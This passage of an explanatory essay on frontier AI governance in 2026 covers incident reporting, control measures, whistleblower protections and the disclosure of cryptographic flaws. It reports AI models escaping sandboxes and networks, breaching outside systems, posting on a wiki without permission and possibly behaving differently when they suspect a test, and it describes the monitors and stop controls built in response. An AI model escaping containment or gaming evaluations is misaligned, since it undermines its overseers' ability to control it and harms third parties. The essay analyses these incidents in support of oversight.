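They also can't easily compare the decision with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, a published standard would have let people judge both models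 the same way.

In another incident that month, most of the delay in stopping a training run came after the alarm. On 20 September a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network and reached the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Yet the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control doesn't shorten the time people take to give that order, but specifying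 in advance which alerts call for an immediate stop would.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of warning, but OpenAI built the system after seeing this attack, and the next one may look different.

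No list of triggers can include dangers that nobody has thought of. A company can partly make up for this by requiring an argument that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas the Challenger engineers failed to stop the launch because they were expected to prove it was unsafe. It will help only if the reviewers can refuse approval, and OpenAI says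 that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation are an aspiration.

### Two proposals for everyone at once

A company's triggers apply only to its own models. Mehta proposes a system for the whole industry, based on Basel III, the international rules that made banks hold larger reserves against risky assets after the 2008 financial crisis.

Anyone who finds a dangerous ability in a model would send a standard report to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass it to one of four expert groups, which deal with hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would already have a plan, such as cutting the model off from the network.

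Three measures would set how strict the everyday controls on a model should be. The first estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do:

C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is how independently it can act, and R is how many people and systems it can affect. A and R are on a scale from 0 to 1. The second counts hours of expert testing and gives less weight to testers who lack independence or access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours from a fully independent tester who can use only the public version would count as 20. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

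R is close to zero in a sealed sandbox, so by the first measure the model with the stray password would look almost harmless until it got out. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for very capable models. The three measures would cover the previous few weeks or months, so that a company couldn't improve its score just before an inspection. But a failed test for a dangerous ability would tighten the controls immediately.

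The coordinator could also notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating two companies' safeguards in the same month. This is the strongest part of the proposal, for the same reason that pooling incident logs speeds up detection. The measures are much less certain, because nobody has calibrated them and companies would try to improve their scores without reducing the danger, as banks did with theirs. The American agencies that Mehta has in mind have no power to demand the reports, and a hostile government could use the reports to spy on or coerce companies.

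The second proposal comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include many Chinese technology companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worried in 2023 that warnings had come too soon, was one of the leaders of the project. It sorts dangers by urgency and by consequences:

| | Limited, easy to correct | Widespread, hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
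| **Urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release, and prepare to take over or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine checks and periodic review | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

The grid is easy to use and helps people choose a kind of response. A wave of AI-generated fraud calls for quick reports between platforms, while a slow loss of skills among students calls for years of monitoring. But the grid sets no numerical thresholds and leaves out how probable the harm is. The four odd runs are urgent because the release is three weeks away, but they belong in the top left if the cause is a misplaced password and in the top right if it is a general tendency to evade control. The step-by-step rule is meant to set how sure the researcher has to be before placing them in the top right.

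Both proposals depend on someone receiving the reports. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Channels open to an insider

The main routes at the end of 2026 are listed below. The first, third and fifth concern what companies report, and the others protect people.

| Route | What it covers | Deadline | Main gap |
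|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: company reports | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Most dangers that have not yet done harm |
| SB 53: employee protection | Catastrophic risks (safety staff); breaches of the law (all employees) | Monthly updates on internal reports | Contractors, outside evaluators, the press |
| EU code of practice: company reports | Serious security breaches; serious harm | 5 days; 15 days | Misbehaviour without measurable harm |
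| EU whistleblower law | Possible breaches of EU law | Set by law for the authorities' response | Going public is mostly a last resort |
| OpenAI's own disclosure rules | Misbehaviour by its models, harmful or not | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | Voluntary |
| US federal AI whistleblower bill | Security weaknesses, violations and serious dangers | None | Not yet law |

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the company in the example would have no deadline to meet, because its model misbehaved in a test and hurt nobody, which the law does not treat as a critical safety incident. A researcher whose job at the company is to assess such risks can still tell a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company must not retaliate. The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities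 pose a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so the damage in the example, at exactly $1 billion, would fall just short.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raises the concern that few people can estimate such a figure for a new kind of risk, and that the uncertainty will keep them quiet. New York, by contrast, protects people who report a danger of significant harm to even one person. SB 53 also leaves out harm of any size from a cyberattack that a human directs.

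The law protects a researcher who goes to the attorney general but doesn't mention one who goes to METR or a newspaper, so legal protection doesn't depend on the size of the step. METR could repeat the test, whereas LawAI thinks the state's agencies still need to acquire the expertise to judge such reports. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The safest route for the researcher may therefore be one of the least useful, unless an evaluator already has the company's permission to talk to staff.

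The internal route can be slow. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff send safety concerns, anonymously or not, to its compliance team, which can pass them to a board committee. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days on reports of misconduct but sets no deadline for safety concerns. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who use their internal channel. Neither rule would be much use three weeks before a release. OpenAI's policy also allows staff to go to an outside authority without telling the company first, but it treats unauthorised disclosure to other outsiders, including the press, as misconduct.

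Legal protection may not save an employee's career. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee can also sue, and once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. This shift in the burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of an objection to a product launch. The company said the two were unrelated, and almost nobody outside it could show otherwise. LawAI expects that a successful employee could win damages under SB 53, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law provides for neither compensatory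 nor punitive damages and will lead to long, expensive cases.

European Union rules protect more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. According to OpenAI's policy, they can also protect someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. But the rules cover possible breaches of EU law, so they may not help someone who reports a danger that no law forbids.

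The company deadlines have a similar gap. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki, and the company did not disclose this until Reuters reported it in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode involved neither a serious breach nor serious harm, so it did not clearly fall under the EU code that OpenAI had signed. Reports under the code also go to officials, not the public.

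OpenAI published its own rules on 16 September. Any employee can flag an incident, even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI should publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These rules would have covered the wiki, and their deadlines are short enough for the researcher with the odd runs. But senior safety staff at OpenAI decide which cases to investigate, and nobody can fine the company for missing a deadline.

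American federal law offers little more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers, including contractors. He tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A draft House bill would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so it could replace parts of SB 53 as well as add to them.

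### When the warning is itself dangerous

Unlike a warning about a stray password, a warning that explains how to break a widely used code could cause the harm it describes. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

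The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), agreed that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Whether secrecy helps depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else finds the same weakness. If engineers can fix it in three months, the chance that someone finds it first is 14%, and keeping the details private until then makes sense. If the weakness is in an encryption standard that will take five years to replace, the chance is 95%. Secrecy can then only delay the discovery, and the people who have to replace the standard need to start before it happens.

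People who run vulnerable systems can start replacing them without knowing how the attack works. A researcher can give the full details to the few people who can confirm the weakness and design a replacement, and tell everyone else only which systems to replace and by when. Attackers could still learn where to look from that wider notice, so it is better to delay it until a replacement exists, if one is coming soon. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate work on security flaws that AI discovers. California's SB 53 also helps by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law.

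Secrecy also makes a warning harder to check. The public has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat, and the NSA is not a neutral judge, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish only their verdict.

Before sharing any details, the researcher should agree with the recipients on what will trigger publication. Sensible triggers are a completed repair, signs that somebody else is using the weakness, and a fixed date, whichever comes first. Without the date, an organisation that doesn't want to pay for the repair can keep the warning secret by never finishing the repair.
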